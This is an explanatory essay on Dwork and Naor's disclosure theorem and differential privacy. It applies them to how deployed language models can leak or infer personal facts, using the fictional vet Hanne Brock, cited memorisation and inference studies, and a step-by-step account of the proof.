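# Dwork and Naor's disclosure theorem and what a deployed AI model can be required to withhold about people

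## Statistical databases, trained models and what each can reveal about a person

The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor published their disclosure theorem in 2010, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Since the 1970s, official statisticians had hoped to promise that nobody would learn anything new about a particular person from their publications. The theorem shows that no useful statistical database can guarantee this, because somebody may already know a fact that, combined with the published figures, reveals a secret. Companies now deploy AI models trained on text about enormous numbers of people, and regulators and customers want limits on what those models reveal. It is not obvious how far the theorem restricts such limits.

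### Official statistics and Dalenius's aim

A statistical database is a collection of records about people from which the keeper intends to release only facts about groups. A health ministry with a row for every patient can publish how common diabetes is among men in their fifties, but should not publish which men have it. Dwork's later review article, *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*, notes that governments use such data to apportion resources, and researchers use it to evaluate treatments and follow the spread of disease. People must supply some of this data by law, as with censuses and tax returns, and they volunteer other data, typically on a promise of confidentiality. The mechanism is the procedure that turns the records into what the public sees. It might produce a table, or it might answer queries one at a time with a little random noise in each answer.

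Statistical offices had practical reasons to worry about that promise. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, traces public opposition to data collection in Europe back to the 1960s. So many Dutch people objected that the 1971 census was the Netherlands' last traditional one. In 1972 the statistician Ivan Fellegi wrote that keeping the public's trust was "literally a question of life or death" for national statistical institutes.

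Publishing only totals does not keep the promise. Suppose a medical database answers any question about a large group, and everyone knows that a certain Mr X is in it. Someone asks how many people in the database carry the sickle cell trait, and the answer is 412. The same person then asks how many people not named X carry it, and the answer is 411. Both groups are large and both answers are correct, and Mr X's status follows by subtraction. (The example is from *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*; the numbers are invented.)

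In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set out what a safe release of statistical data would have to achieve. As Dwork and Naor put it, access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without access. This guarantee is absolute because it allows no difference between what someone knows about a person before the release and what they know after it.

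The aim is attractive because it covers every kind of secret, so nobody has to list the sensitive ones in advance. It is also fair to the database's keeper, who is responsible only for what the release adds to what is already known. A census bureau, for example, is not to blame if a person has already posted her medical history on the web.

Taken literally, though, the aim forbids too much. *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* gives the example of a reader who believes that everyone has two left feet. When the reader learns from the database that this is wrong, their belief about every person changes, including people whose data it doesn't contain. That counts as a disclosure about each of them. Hardly anyone would call it a loss of privacy, and one might hope to rescue the aim by excluding such harmless cases.

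### The height example

Dwork and Naor use an example about height to show that this hope fails. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody knows that Terry Gross, the American radio interviewer, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Knowledge like this, from any source other than the mechanism's output, is called auxiliary information.

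Suppose the database holds the heights of 40,000 Lithuanian women, and their average is 5 feet 6 inches. Before seeing the table, a reader who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman has only a vague idea of that average, perhaps that it lies between 5 feet 2 and 5 feet 8. That puts Gross between 5 feet and 5 feet 6, which is roughly what one would guess about a woman one had never met. The table alone contains nothing about Gross. But a reader who has both facts can subtract two inches from 5 feet 6 and get her height, 5 feet 4. Adding noise to the published average barely protects her, since an average that is off by a tenth of an inch still gives her height to within a tenth of an inch.

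Gross need not be in the database. She is American, so the Lithuanian average includes no measurement of her, and deleting her record or never collecting it would not change the result. Even if she were among the 40,000 women, removing her would change their average by only about one twenty-thousandth of an inch. No choice about her own data would have protected her, whereas Mr X's trait was revealed because his own record was in the count.

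The story also requires that the averages be hard to get any other way, a condition Dwork states in a retelling where Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If an encyclopedia printed the averages, the reader could have worked out the height without the database, and Dalenius's aim would still be met.

Dwork and Naor grant that their adversary, who knows how a person's height compares with a Lithuanian average, is "arguably contrived". They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, for any useful mechanism and any secret worth protecting, there is some fact that, like the remark about Gross, would reveal the secret when combined with the mechanism's output. They do not show that anyone is likely to know that fact.

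### How a language model comes to make statements about people

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are close to random at first, but training adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. The text these sentences come from is called the training data. According to OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111*, the company's datasets contain trillions of tokens (words, fragments of words and their equivalents in images and sound), and some of the material may include personal information.

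A deployed model of this kind can produce information about a person from its training data through its weights, from the text in its context, or by applying general patterns to facts the user supplies. The fictional case of Hanne Brock, a veterinary surgeon, illustrates all three.

A model's weights can reveal a fact about a person even though they contain no file on that person. For example, Hanne Brock's practice went bankrupt in 2014, the local paper ran the story, and a dozen websites copied it. The copies ended up in a model's training data. Years later, a stranger asks the model only what became of Hanne Brock's practice, and it answers that the practice went bankrupt in 2014. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats personal data in a model as an association between a person, a property and a value that training has fixed well enough for someone to recover it. Here the person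 is Brock, the property is what happened to her practice, and the value is bankruptcy.

OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of what they train on, and likens them to a teacher who can explain a subject without reciting the textbook. It acknowledges on the same page that answers may include personal information about people who appear repeatedly on the public internet. The teacher comparison is also a little generous, because models retain some passages exactly, which is known as memorisation. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, gave the open model Pythia-6.9b the text that had preceded 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its training data. The model reproduced 13.6% of them character for character. Pythia-6.9b is small by current standards, and the figure should not be applied to ChatGPT.

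A model's context consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents, stored memories or search results that the surrounding software adds. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls it a "working memory", as distinct from the training data. Brock's new practice uses an AI assistant that can read her calendar. A client asks for an appointment on Tuesday morning, and the assistant replies that Dr Brock has dialysis then. The model's weights contain nothing about Brock's kidneys, so the assistant could not have revealed the dialysis if she had kept it out of the calendar.

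A more discreet assistant might write only that Brock is at the hospital for four hours every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. A client who has had a relative on dialysis will recognise the timetable. *InferPriv* (2026) measured how often recipients can infer a secret in this way when assistants that hold a user's personal details write to third parties. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash stated the secret outright in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient's three best guesses included it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. As with the table of heights, the recipient learns the secret by combining the message with other knowledge.

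Search results enter the context in the same way. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. This matters because many websites ask for a pet's name before resetting a password.

A model can use general patterns to infer something about Brock without any earlier data about her. A neighbour, without naming Brock, tells a model that the local vet is 34, has stopped taking X-rays, leaves the cats' litter trays to a colleague and turned down wine at a party, and asks what might be going on. The model draws on ordinary medical writing about radiation, infections that cats carry, and alcohol, and answers that the vet may well be pregnant. As in the height example, the widely available system supplies a general fact and someone who knows the person supplies a particular one. The inference can also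 be wrong. A bad back would explain the X-rays (lead aprons are heavy) and the litter trays, and painkillers would explain the wine.

The supplied facts can be much less obviously revealing than these. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) analyzes a short public post whose writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions paying 28 for karak (a spiced milk tea) and snacks, and recalls watching the Asian Games opening ceremony after school in 2010. The place name and the price point to Qatar. The school memory suggests the writer was ten to fifteen in 2010, and the paper estimates the writer's present age at 28 to 33. That range is slightly too high, since someone that age in 2010 would be at most 31 in 2026, but it is close enough to worry a writer who thought the post was anonymous.

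The bankruptcy and the dialysis are leaks, meaning outputs that reveal something about Brock because her data was in the training set or the context. The pregnancy is an inference, a conclusion that general patterns plus some facts about her would support even if nobody had ever used her data. Researchers have studied these risks unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the decade to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either training data resurfacing or protecting users' chats from exposure through the provider. The remaining 8% covered inference, leaks from an assistant's context and the gathering of scattered public facts.

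### How much can anyone require a model to withhold?

A withholding requirement is a rule, legal or technical, about what a system must not reveal about individuals. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, already set one in an opinion of December 2024. It said that a model can be treated as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining from it the personal data of people in its training set is "insignificant". That test covers Brock's bankruptcy, but not her calendar, which was never training data, or the neighbour's question. A hospital buying an assistant might write a much broader rule that the system must never reveal health information about an identifiable person, which would cover the dialysis and perhaps the pregnancy. Dalenius's aim, applied to a model, would be broader still, because it would require that nobody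 could learn anything about a person by using the model that they could not have learned without it.

If a useful release always reveals something about someone, that last version of the rule looks impossible to meet, and a developer facing a complaint might go further and argue that no such rule is fair. But Dwork and Naor wrote that their result should not lead anyone to abandon the study of disclosure limitation, and they argued for differential privacy, which promises only that a release would come out almost the same with or without any one person's data. The developer's argument is also weak in the dialysis case, because the assistant could have offered the client a Wednesday and been just as useful. It is stronger in the pregnancy case, where the developer could make the answer impossible only by removing medical knowledge that doctors and pregnant women want the model to have. The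 theorem does not show how many real cases resemble each of these two cases.

A printed average gives every reader the same information, whereas a developer can train a model to decline particular questions. OpenAI reports training its models to avoid requests for private or sensitive information about individuals. A rule could therefore try to require silence about everyone, but a model that would not discuss people could not summarise the news or help with a biography. Silence about named people would also still let a neighbour ask what it usually means when a woman of 34 stops taking X-rays. Dwork and Naor state that their results cover databases that answer questions one at a time, so answering that way does not by itself exempt a model from the theorem. But they also assume that the mechanism is useful, meaning that anyone consulting it can reliably learn most of the answers to some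 fixed set of questions about the data. It is not clear that a chatbot meets that description if it declines some requests and words its answers differently each time.

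## What Dwork and Naor proved, step by step

The theorem covers only useful mechanisms, because one that always publishes a blank page reveals nothing about anybody. Dwork and Naor represent the answers that a useful release should convey as a string of ones and zeros called the utility vector, w. People cannot predict w. When a health ministry publishes a table of how many people in each age group have each illness, the utility vector is that table in binary.

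### The parties to the proof

The ministry's database, DB, is a random draw from a distribution D. D represents everything people already know about the data, and everyone in the proof knows D. In Dwork and Naor's example, D might include the fact that every row describes somebody with at least two pets.

A privacy breach is a string that passes a test, C. The test takes three inputs (D, the database, and a proposed string) and accepts or rejects the string. For example, a test might accept only the correct diagnosis code of a particular patient. Passing the test must be hard for someone who knows only D, since the ministry cannot protect a fact that anyone could guess. It must also be possible for someone who has the whole database, because otherwise the ministry could publish every raw record without causing a breach. The theorem covers any test that meets these two conditions.

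Three procedures take part, and they differ in what they get to see:

| Procedure | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary information generator | D and the whole database | A string of auxiliary information, z |
| Adversary | D, z and the release | An attempt at a breach |
| Simulator | D and z | An attempt at a breach |

The simulator is there for comparison. If a mechanism achieved Dalenius's aim, the adversary, which has the release, would do no better than the simulator, which lacks it. Dwork and Naor prove that for any mechanism and any test there are a generator and an adversary such that

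Pr[adversary wins] − Pr[simulator wins] ≥ Δ

where Δ can be close to 1. This holds against every simulator, however ingenious, and for every distribution D that satisfies certain assumptions.

### How unpredictable the answers must be

The main assumption concerns min-entropy, which measures in bits how hard a value is to guess. It depends only on the single most likely outcome:

min-entropy of X = −log₂(probability of the most likely value of X)

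A fair coin toss has one bit. A random four-digit PIN has about 13.3 bits, because all 10,000 possibilities are equally likely. But if one person in eight chooses 1234, however evenly everyone else spreads their choices, a PIN has only three bits, because a thief who always tries 1234 gets in one time in eight.

An average measure of uncertainty would not show this. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, repeats an example of a system that reveals an entire secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. On average, seven eighths of the uncertainty survives, but a one-in-eight chance of revealing everything would be unacceptable if the secret were a cryptographic key.

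The simplest version of the theorem deals with a mechanism that reveals the utility vector exactly, and it assumes the following:

1. The utility vector has min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + Υ bits, where ℓ is the length of the secret in bits and Υ (upsilon) is a margin that a later step uses up.
2. With probability at least 1 − γ, the database contains a breach of length ℓ.
3. Nobody who has only D and the release can produce a breach with probability above μ.

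The last of these is generous to the ministry. It means that the release is safe in the hands of readers with no auxiliary information. (If it were not, nobody would need a theorem to see the problem.)

### Hiding a diagnosis in a table of counts

Suppose a patient has one of sixteen diagnoses, so that four bits identify it, and the correct four are 1011. A clerk at the ministry plays the part of the generator. The clerk has read the records and knows which table is about to appear. Four of its counts are 412, 387, 95 and 260. Writing 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one gives 0110. The clerk now compares 1011 with 0110 position by position, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and gets 1101. (Programmers call this operation XOR.)

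The clerk hands out 1101 and a note of which four counts to use. Until the table is published, 1101 is useless to an outsider, who cannot predict whether each count will be odd or even. All sixteen combinations are equally likely, and each would turn 1101 into a different diagnosis. After that, anyone with the note can read off 0110 from the table, compare it with 1101 in the same way, and recover the diagnosis, 1011.

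Cryptographers call a string like 0110 a one-time pad. A random pad as long as the message hides the message perfectly, provided nobody uses the pad twice. Ordinarily the sender and recipient must share the pad secretly beforehand, but here the ministry delivers it by publishing the table.

Dwork and Naor need the proof to work for any useful mechanism, including those whose answers are much less random than these four counts. The number of ninety-year-olds with measles, for example, is nearly always zero, so it makes a poor pad. They therefore use a strong extractor, a function that takes the utility vector and a random seed and returns a shorter string that is almost perfectly random, even to someone who knows the seed. One simple kind computes each bit of the pad by checking whether a randomly chosen set of answers contains an odd or even number of ones. The seed records which answers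 are in each set.

"Almost" means that no test can tell the seed and the pad apart from truly random bits with an advantage greater than some chosen error. The leftover hash lemma, a standard result, requires the min-entropy going in to exceed the length of the pad by 2 log₂(1/error) bits, which the margin Υ provides.

The pad and the secret also come from the same database, so one might reveal something about the other. In the ministry's table, the patient's own record is part of one of the counts. Dwork and Naor deal with this by requiring 3ℓ bits where a pad needs only ℓ. Suppose that, with probability above 2^−ℓ, the database holds a secret that, once known, leaves the answers with less than ℓ + Υ bits of min-entropy. Someone could then try to guess the whole utility vector by picking a secret at random and naming the likeliest answers given that secret. The random pick is right with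 probability 2^−ℓ, and the answers are then right with probability above 2^−(ℓ+Υ). Multiplying these by the chance that the database holds such a secret gives more than 2^−(3ℓ+Υ), which contradicts the assumption about min-entropy. Such secrets therefore occur with probability at most 2^−ℓ, and all others leave the answers with enough min-entropy for the extractor.

The general procedure is the same as the clerk's. The generator finds a secret y in the database, computes the utility vector, picks a seed s, and uses it to extract a pad r from the vector. It then gives out s and y XOR r. The adversary learns the utility vector from the release, recomputes r using the seed, and recovers y. This succeeds whenever a breach of the right length exists, which happens with probability at least 1 − γ.

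The simulator holds the seed and a string that is nearly indistinguishable from coin tosses, whatever the secret happens to be. It could have tossed the coins itself, so having the string barely helps. Its chance of success is at most μ + error + 2^−ℓ, where the last term covers the rare secrets that give away too much about the answers. Subtracting one bound from the other gives

Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + error + 2^−ℓ)

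### How much a release has to contain

A 20-bit secret singles out one possibility in about a million. For a secret of that length and an error of 2^−20, the margin Υ is 2 × 20 = 40 bits, and the useful answers need 3 × 20 + 40 = 100 bits of min-entropy. If γ is 0.01 and μ is 0.001, the gap Δ is about 0.989. Someone with both the auxiliary string and the release learns the secret at least 99% of the time, while someone with only the string learns it about once in a thousand attempts.

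A hundred bits of min-entropy is not a lot for a statistical table. A count that outsiders can predict only to within a dozen or so either way has about five bits. Twenty such counts would have a hundred bits in total if they vary independently, and a ministry publishes twenty counts when it reports two illnesses across ten age groups.

Mestel calculates the most that a release could help anyone guess a secret connected with the data, a quantity sometimes called Dalenius leakage. If the mechanism uses no randomness, the release multiplies the average chance of a correct guess by at most the number of possible outputs. A single yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double that chance. Raising the chance of guessing a 20-bit secret from one in a million to near certainty takes about a million possible outputs, or 20 bits. Dwork and Naor require 100 bits because their construction has to work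 for any mechanism while keeping the auxiliary string harmless before the release. Their theorem as proved does not cover a release with, say, 50 bits, but such a release is not necessarily safe.

This condition is easy to overlook. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) restates the theorem as applying to any mechanism that releases "non-trivial information", with no entropy requirement. In its proof sketch, an adversary knows everyone's record except one and tries to work out whether that last person is in the database. The sketch assumes that one person's presence changes the output "significantly", which does not follow from the output carrying some information. A slight shift in someone's probability of being in a database is also a far weaker result than a jump from one chance in a thousand to 99%.

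Dwork's *Differential Privacy*, published at a conference in 2006, contains an earlier version of the theorem and credits it as joint work with Naor. That version has stricter conditions, requiring that every database contain a breach of the chosen length and that the answers remain unpredictable given any possible secret of that length. Checking this would mean working out how each secret relates to the answers. The 2010 version instead uses a single number that depends only on the answers, which introduces a small extra term, 2^−ℓ, in the gap.

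### Noisy answers

Suppose the ministry adds random noise to every count before publishing, so the clerk cannot predict the published counts. If the clerk builds the pad from 387 and the published count is 388, one bit of the pad flips and the adversary recovers the wrong diagnosis.

Dwork and Naor get around this with a tool from work on fingerprints. Two scans of the same finger are hardly ever identical, so a scan makes a bad cryptographic key. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) describes a procedure that turns one scan into a nearly random key and a public helper string. Any later scan close enough to the original yields the same key when combined with the helper string. The key remains nearly random to someone who has only the helper string.

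A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the useful answers are three random bits, the clerk's copy reads 101, and a noisy copy differs from it in at most one place. The clerk announces that the first two bits differ from each other and so do the last two. Only 101 and 010 fit that description. A reader whose noisy copy reads 100 can tell that the clerk's is 101, because 100 differs from 101 in one place and from 010 in two. Somebody with no copy cannot tell which of the two is right. The announcement removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, and the remaining bit can serve as a one-bit pad.

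In the theorem, the clerk runs the mechanism privately to get one noisy version of the answers, then builds the pad and the helper string from it. The adversary sees a different noisy version. If there are 1,000 answers and each version gets at most 50 wrong, the two versions differ in at most 100 places, and a fuzzy extractor that tolerates 100 errors gives both parties the same pad.

The helper string depends on the data, so it might itself reveal the secret. Dwork and Naor avoid this by having the clerk compute it from a simulated release. Nobody can then learn more from the helper string than from an ordinary release, which by assumption produces a breach on its own with probability at most μ. The gap Δ is the same as before, but the min-entropy required of the noisy answers rises to 3ℓ plus the length of the helper string. With a 20-bit secret and a 300-bit helper string, that makes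 360 bits.

A ministry could defeat the construction by making its table so noisy that no fuzzy extractor could correct the errors, but readers would then learn little from the table. Some tables are quite noisy but still useful, and the proof covers these only if the available fuzzy extractors can correct their errors.

### Computing power and encryption

Cryptographers often rely on an attack needing more computing than anyone has, but this one needs very little. The clerk only has to run the mechanism and compute a pad, and the adversary only has to read the release and undo the XOR. Dwork and Naor note that both jobs take little computing as long as the clerk can find the secret in the database efficiently, which is easy when the secret is a diagnosis in a patient's row. More computing would not help the simulator, because Dodis and colleagues define their extractors so that the pad looks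 random even to somebody with unlimited computing power.

The theorem may seem to prove too much, because encryption appears to achieve what the theorem rules out. In 1982, five years after Dalenius's paper, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, which requires that an eavesdropper learn nothing about a message from its encrypted form that they could not have learned without it. This is close to Dalenius's aim, with "encrypted message" in place of "database", and encryption schemes meet the requirement under standard assumptions about computing.

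Encryption is different because it uses a key. Suppose a message is either 0 or 1, and the clerk knows which. Dwork explains that knowing the message doesn't tell the clerk what the encrypted version will look like, so the clerk cannot use the encrypted version to set up a pad with the eavesdropper. The intended recipient has the key and can read the message. The eavesdropper sees what is effectively noise, which is acceptable because nobody wants the encrypted message to be useful to the eavesdropper.

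A statistical table has no such division, because the ministry wants the public to read it and the adversary is a member of the public. Wu, Xia and He (2017) observe in *Information Theory of Data Privacy* that a data release has no deciphering step, so legitimate users and adversaries extract information in the same way. The ministry could encrypt its table and give the key only to approved researchers. That would keep the pad from everyone else, but a researcher who came across the clerk's string would be in the adversary's position.

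### Would anyone really hold such a string?

Dwork and Naor's set-up is contrived, and the clerk is its most contrived part. Someone who has read a patient's record and wants to expose it can simply state the diagnosis, so the proof is a far-fetched account of how secrets usually get out.

It is much stronger as a refutation. An absolute guarantee has to hold whatever people already know, so one harmless-looking string is enough to break it, and a ministry cannot inspect every string in circulation. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) give a simpler construction in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*. Before the count of people with the sickle cell trait is published, somebody might truthfully say, "Either the published count will be something other than 412, or Mr X has the trait." If one man in ten like him has the trait, and 412 has a 1% chance of being the published count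 whether or not he has it, this statement raises the probability that he has it from 10% to about 10.1%. If the count then turns out to be 412, the probability becomes 100%.

Their version does not apply if people already know the secret or what the count will be, or if some possible output would reveal the secret by itself. Datta and colleagues agree that the adversary in the original theorem was not very realistic, but add that the result made researchers give up looking for a mechanism that prevents such disclosures in every case.

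Such facts can also arise without a clerk who is trying to expose someone. An employee might mention to friends that she earns exactly the median for her grade. The friends learn roughly how her pay ranks within the grade, but not how much she earns. If the company later publishes its medians, perhaps because a pay transparency law requires it, her friends will know her salary.

That example is open to an objection from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Inferential or Differential*. They point out that the proof models the adversary as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, whereas a human being also considers what information means. If people hear that someone goes for HIV check-ups ten times as often as average, they will draw conclusions at once, without needing to know the average. On this view, the remark has already invaded the person's privacy, and it is wrong to blame the statistics.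 The employee's friends likewise knew from the start that she was not among the best paid.

This seems a fair criticism of the height example, but it does not apply to the proof. The auxiliary information there is something like 1101 and a random seed, which are as meaningless to a person as to a machine. The bound on the simulator comes from probability and does not assume any limit on what machines can do, so it covers people as well. The objection is relevant to how often the theorem matters in practice. Most of what people know about each other is unlike random noise and already revealing, so a release adds to an existing disclosure. Wang and colleagues conclude that the practical implication of the theorem is unclear.

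Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, question whether the disclosure in the height example is a breach. They observe that the proof requires the secret to have less min-entropy than the useful answers. But someone who knows how heights are distributed in the population can closely predict the average of a large sample. If women's heights have a standard deviation of 2.5 inches, the average of 40,000 of them has a standard deviation of about an eightieth of an inch. Such a person could have worked out Terry Gross's height without the table, so Saeidian and colleagues would not attribute the disclosure to the table.

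They do not dispute the mathematics. In fact they prove a close relative of the theorem: whenever a mechanism discloses one attribute of the data, it also discloses another with lower min-entropy. The disagreement is over whose knowledge should count as the starting point. Most people who look up an average do so because they don't know it, and for them the height would be news too. (The theorem does not depend on that uncertainty being about the distribution itself, since it holds even when everyone agrees on a single D. That separates it from the "no-free-lunch" theorem of Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, which concerns privacy under every possible distribution.)

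### What one bad string does and does not prove

The fact that some auxiliary string would turn a release into a disclosure does not mean that every release harms everyone.

Most readers of the ministry's table hold no such string, and no single reader could hold harmless ones for the whole population. Suppose the database covers 40,000 patients, each with an independent 20-bit secret, for a total of 800,000 bits. The table is published without noise and has 2^100 possible versions. By Mestel's bound, it can multiply a reader's chance of guessing all the secrets by at most 2^100. A reader who ended up knowing them all must have had all but about 100 bits' worth before the table came out, so nearly all of the harm would be the fault of whoever supplied the strings.

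Wu and colleagues also narrow the theorem. They read it as showing that any useful release must leak something, and argue that the leak per person can still be small if every adversary starts out sufficiently uncertain about the data. Their example of a large dataset is the roughly 100 million film ratings that Netflix released, about which an adversary could have more than 100 million bits of uncertainty, by their estimate. The clerk's string for a 20-bit secret removes only about 20 of those bits. Someone who holds the string is nearly as uncertain about the dataset as everyone else, but would still learn the secret from a sufficiently informative release. Requiring a minimum level of uncertainty about the data as a whole therefore excludes this adversary only if the minimum is set almost as high as possible.

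The theorem also does not make any particular disclosure unavoidable, because the generator writes the string to fit an existing mechanism. If the ministry hears that somebody is using odd and even counts as a pad, it can round every count to the nearest ten. All the counts are then even, the pad becomes 0000, and the holder of 1101 arrives at the wrong diagnosis. The rounded table is still useful, and if it keeps enough min-entropy, a clerk who knows about the rounding can write a new string based on the tens digits. The ministry can block that string too once it knows about it, but it cannot guarantee in advance that it has blocked every such string.

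## Writing a privacy demand that a useful system can meet

A health ministry controls how it uses a patient's record, but not what its readers already know about her. It can therefore promise that its published table will be almost the same whether or not her record is in the database. This guarantee is relative because it compares the table produced with her record to the one produced without it, rather than what a reader knows before and after seeing the table.

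### The table with and without one record

Differential privacy turns that promise into an inequality. Take any two databases, x and x′, that differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The ministry chooses ε (epsilon), and smaller values protect people better. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. At ε = 0, a record makes no difference. Changing every patient's record, one after another, would then make no difference either, so the table could not depend on anyone's illness and would be useless.

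The probabilities come from random noise that the ministry adds, and an exact count fails the test at any ε. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain the idea for the 2020 US census, the first whose redistricting data had formal privacy guarantees. Suppose the true number of 52-year-old women is 523 with a woman named Jessie and 522 without her. What 523 reveals about Jessie depends on what the reader already knows, and they suggest that experts would disagree about it. With noise, either database can produce 523 or 522, so the bureau can avoid that question and compare how often each database produces each number.

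The noise added to a count usually follows a Laplace distribution, in which larger errors are exponentially rarer. One person changes a count by at most one, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, which is ten people at ε = 0.1. The two counts that exposed Mr X's sickle cell trait, 412 and 411, might come out as 419 and 423, and subtracting the second from the first would then give −4 instead of 1.

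Epsilons add up when several questions are answered from the same records, so those two counts together have an epsilon of 0.2. A hundred such answers could bring the total to 10, so a rule that limits epsilon for each answer but not in total gives little protection. Watson points out that the noise also distorts counts of small groups proportionally more. An average error of ten is 0.1% of a group of 10,000 but 10% of a group of 100.

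The inequality limits how much the patient's record can raise the chance of any harm that follows from the table. Suppose that without her record there is a 2% chance that an insurer reads the table and raises her premium. With her record, the chance is at most 2% × 1.105, or about 2.2%. This limit holds whatever else the insurer knows and however it uses the table.

Someone who holds the clerk's string from Dwork and Naor's proof may still work out the patient's diagnosis. But the string would have worked almost as well with a table that omitted her record, so leaving her out would have done little to protect her, as in the Terry Gross example.

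### What a large epsilon allows

The protection is weaker for a group than for one person. Changing ten people's records at ε = 0.1 can multiply a probability by e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7. Wu and colleagues mention an old man whose 100 descendants all join a genetic database. Changing all 100 descendants' records can multiply a probability by e^10, or about 22,000.

A ministry that sets ε = 10 for a single person allows the same factor of 22,000 for her record alone. Multiplying 2% by 22,000 gives no limit, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. Applying the inequality to the chance that her premium stays the same gives a ceiling of 99.996% on the chance of harm. The Laplace noise would average a tenth of a person in size. Rounding to the nearest whole number would recover the true count 99.3% of the time, so the subtraction that exposed Mr X would work again.

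Some mechanisms with a large ε reveal much less than the bound allows, but showing this requires evidence other than the bound. A rule that requires "differential privacy" without specifying a value for ε imposes almost no constraint.

Many systems use a looser version that adds a small constant, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the inequality. Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misinterpret this version. A ministry with 40,000 patients could pick one at random, publish that patient's complete record, and satisfy the looser version with ε = 0 and δ = 1/40,000. A rule that permits a δ should therefore require it to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

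The rule also has to state what counts as one person's data. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, discuss a case from Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala in which Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends there. Deleting Bob's account and his links leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which would not exist without him. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the guarantee should cover that link.

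### When other people's records give someone away

Suppose Bob and 99 other passengers are in quarantine on a ship with an infection so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. The port authority adds noise to the number of cases at ε = 0.1 and publishes the result, 93. The noise was −7 if everyone is infected and 93 if nobody is, and noise of 93 is about 5,400 times less likely. A reader who thought the two possibilities equally probable is now 99.98% sure that Bob is infected.

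Although Bob may not be reassured, the authority has kept its promise to him, because the other 99 records would have led to the same conclusion without his.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala made this objection in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), using a medical database with correlated records. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that a release that lets readers tell two databases apart can't meet the before-and-after guarantee for every possible distribution of the data, because one can always imagine a population in which Bob is infected in the first database and healthy in the second. In the ship example, the first database has 100 cases and the second has none.

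A guarantee that holds for every population would have to apply the differential privacy inequality to any two databases, however many records they differ in, a requirement known as free-lunch privacy. At ε = 0.1, a count over 40,000 patients would then need Laplace noise with an average magnitude of 400,000.

Lowering ε does not remove the difficulty in general. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) shows that for every ε above zero, some differentially private mechanism and some correlated database together leak almost as much about one record as publishing it would, a result that Saeidian and colleagues restate. A smaller ε only means that the correlated database must be larger for this to happen.

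### Assuming something about the data

Anyone who wants a before-and-after guarantee from a useful release therefore has to assume something about the data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's later framework, Pufferfish, makes the assumption explicit. The author of the rule lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that readers must not be able to tell apart, and the probability distributions that might plausibly describe the data. For every listed pair s and s′, every listed distribution θ and every output y, the mechanism must satisfy

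Pr[M = y | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M = y | s′, θ]

By Bayes' rule, a reader who believes θ will change their odds between s and s′ by at most a factor of e^ε. On the ship, s is "Bob is infected" and s′ is "Bob is not infected". If the list includes the all-or-none distribution, Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 must average 1,000 in magnitude, although the count cannot exceed 100. In a city where the infection spreads only within households of up to five, noise averaging 50 is enough, and a count in the thousands remains useful with that much noise.

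If the infection also spreads through a school, the guarantee no longer holds, though the published table will look the same. Somebody has to choose the list, and Wu and colleagues complain that earlier models of this type restrict what adversaries know with almost no discussion of which restrictions are reasonable. Their complaint is serious for a regulator, who would have to defend the list to the people it leaves out.

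Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, take the position of a policy-maker who can require a certain ε but cannot choose the algorithm. They ask how far the output can then shift a reader's odds about one person, whom they call Athena. If the largest possible factor is e^ν (ν is the Greek letter nu), then:

- ν = ε when everyone's data are independent;
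- ν can reach 2ε when Athena's identical twin is also in the database;
- ν can reach nε when the database consists of n clones of Athena, which is the situation on the ship.

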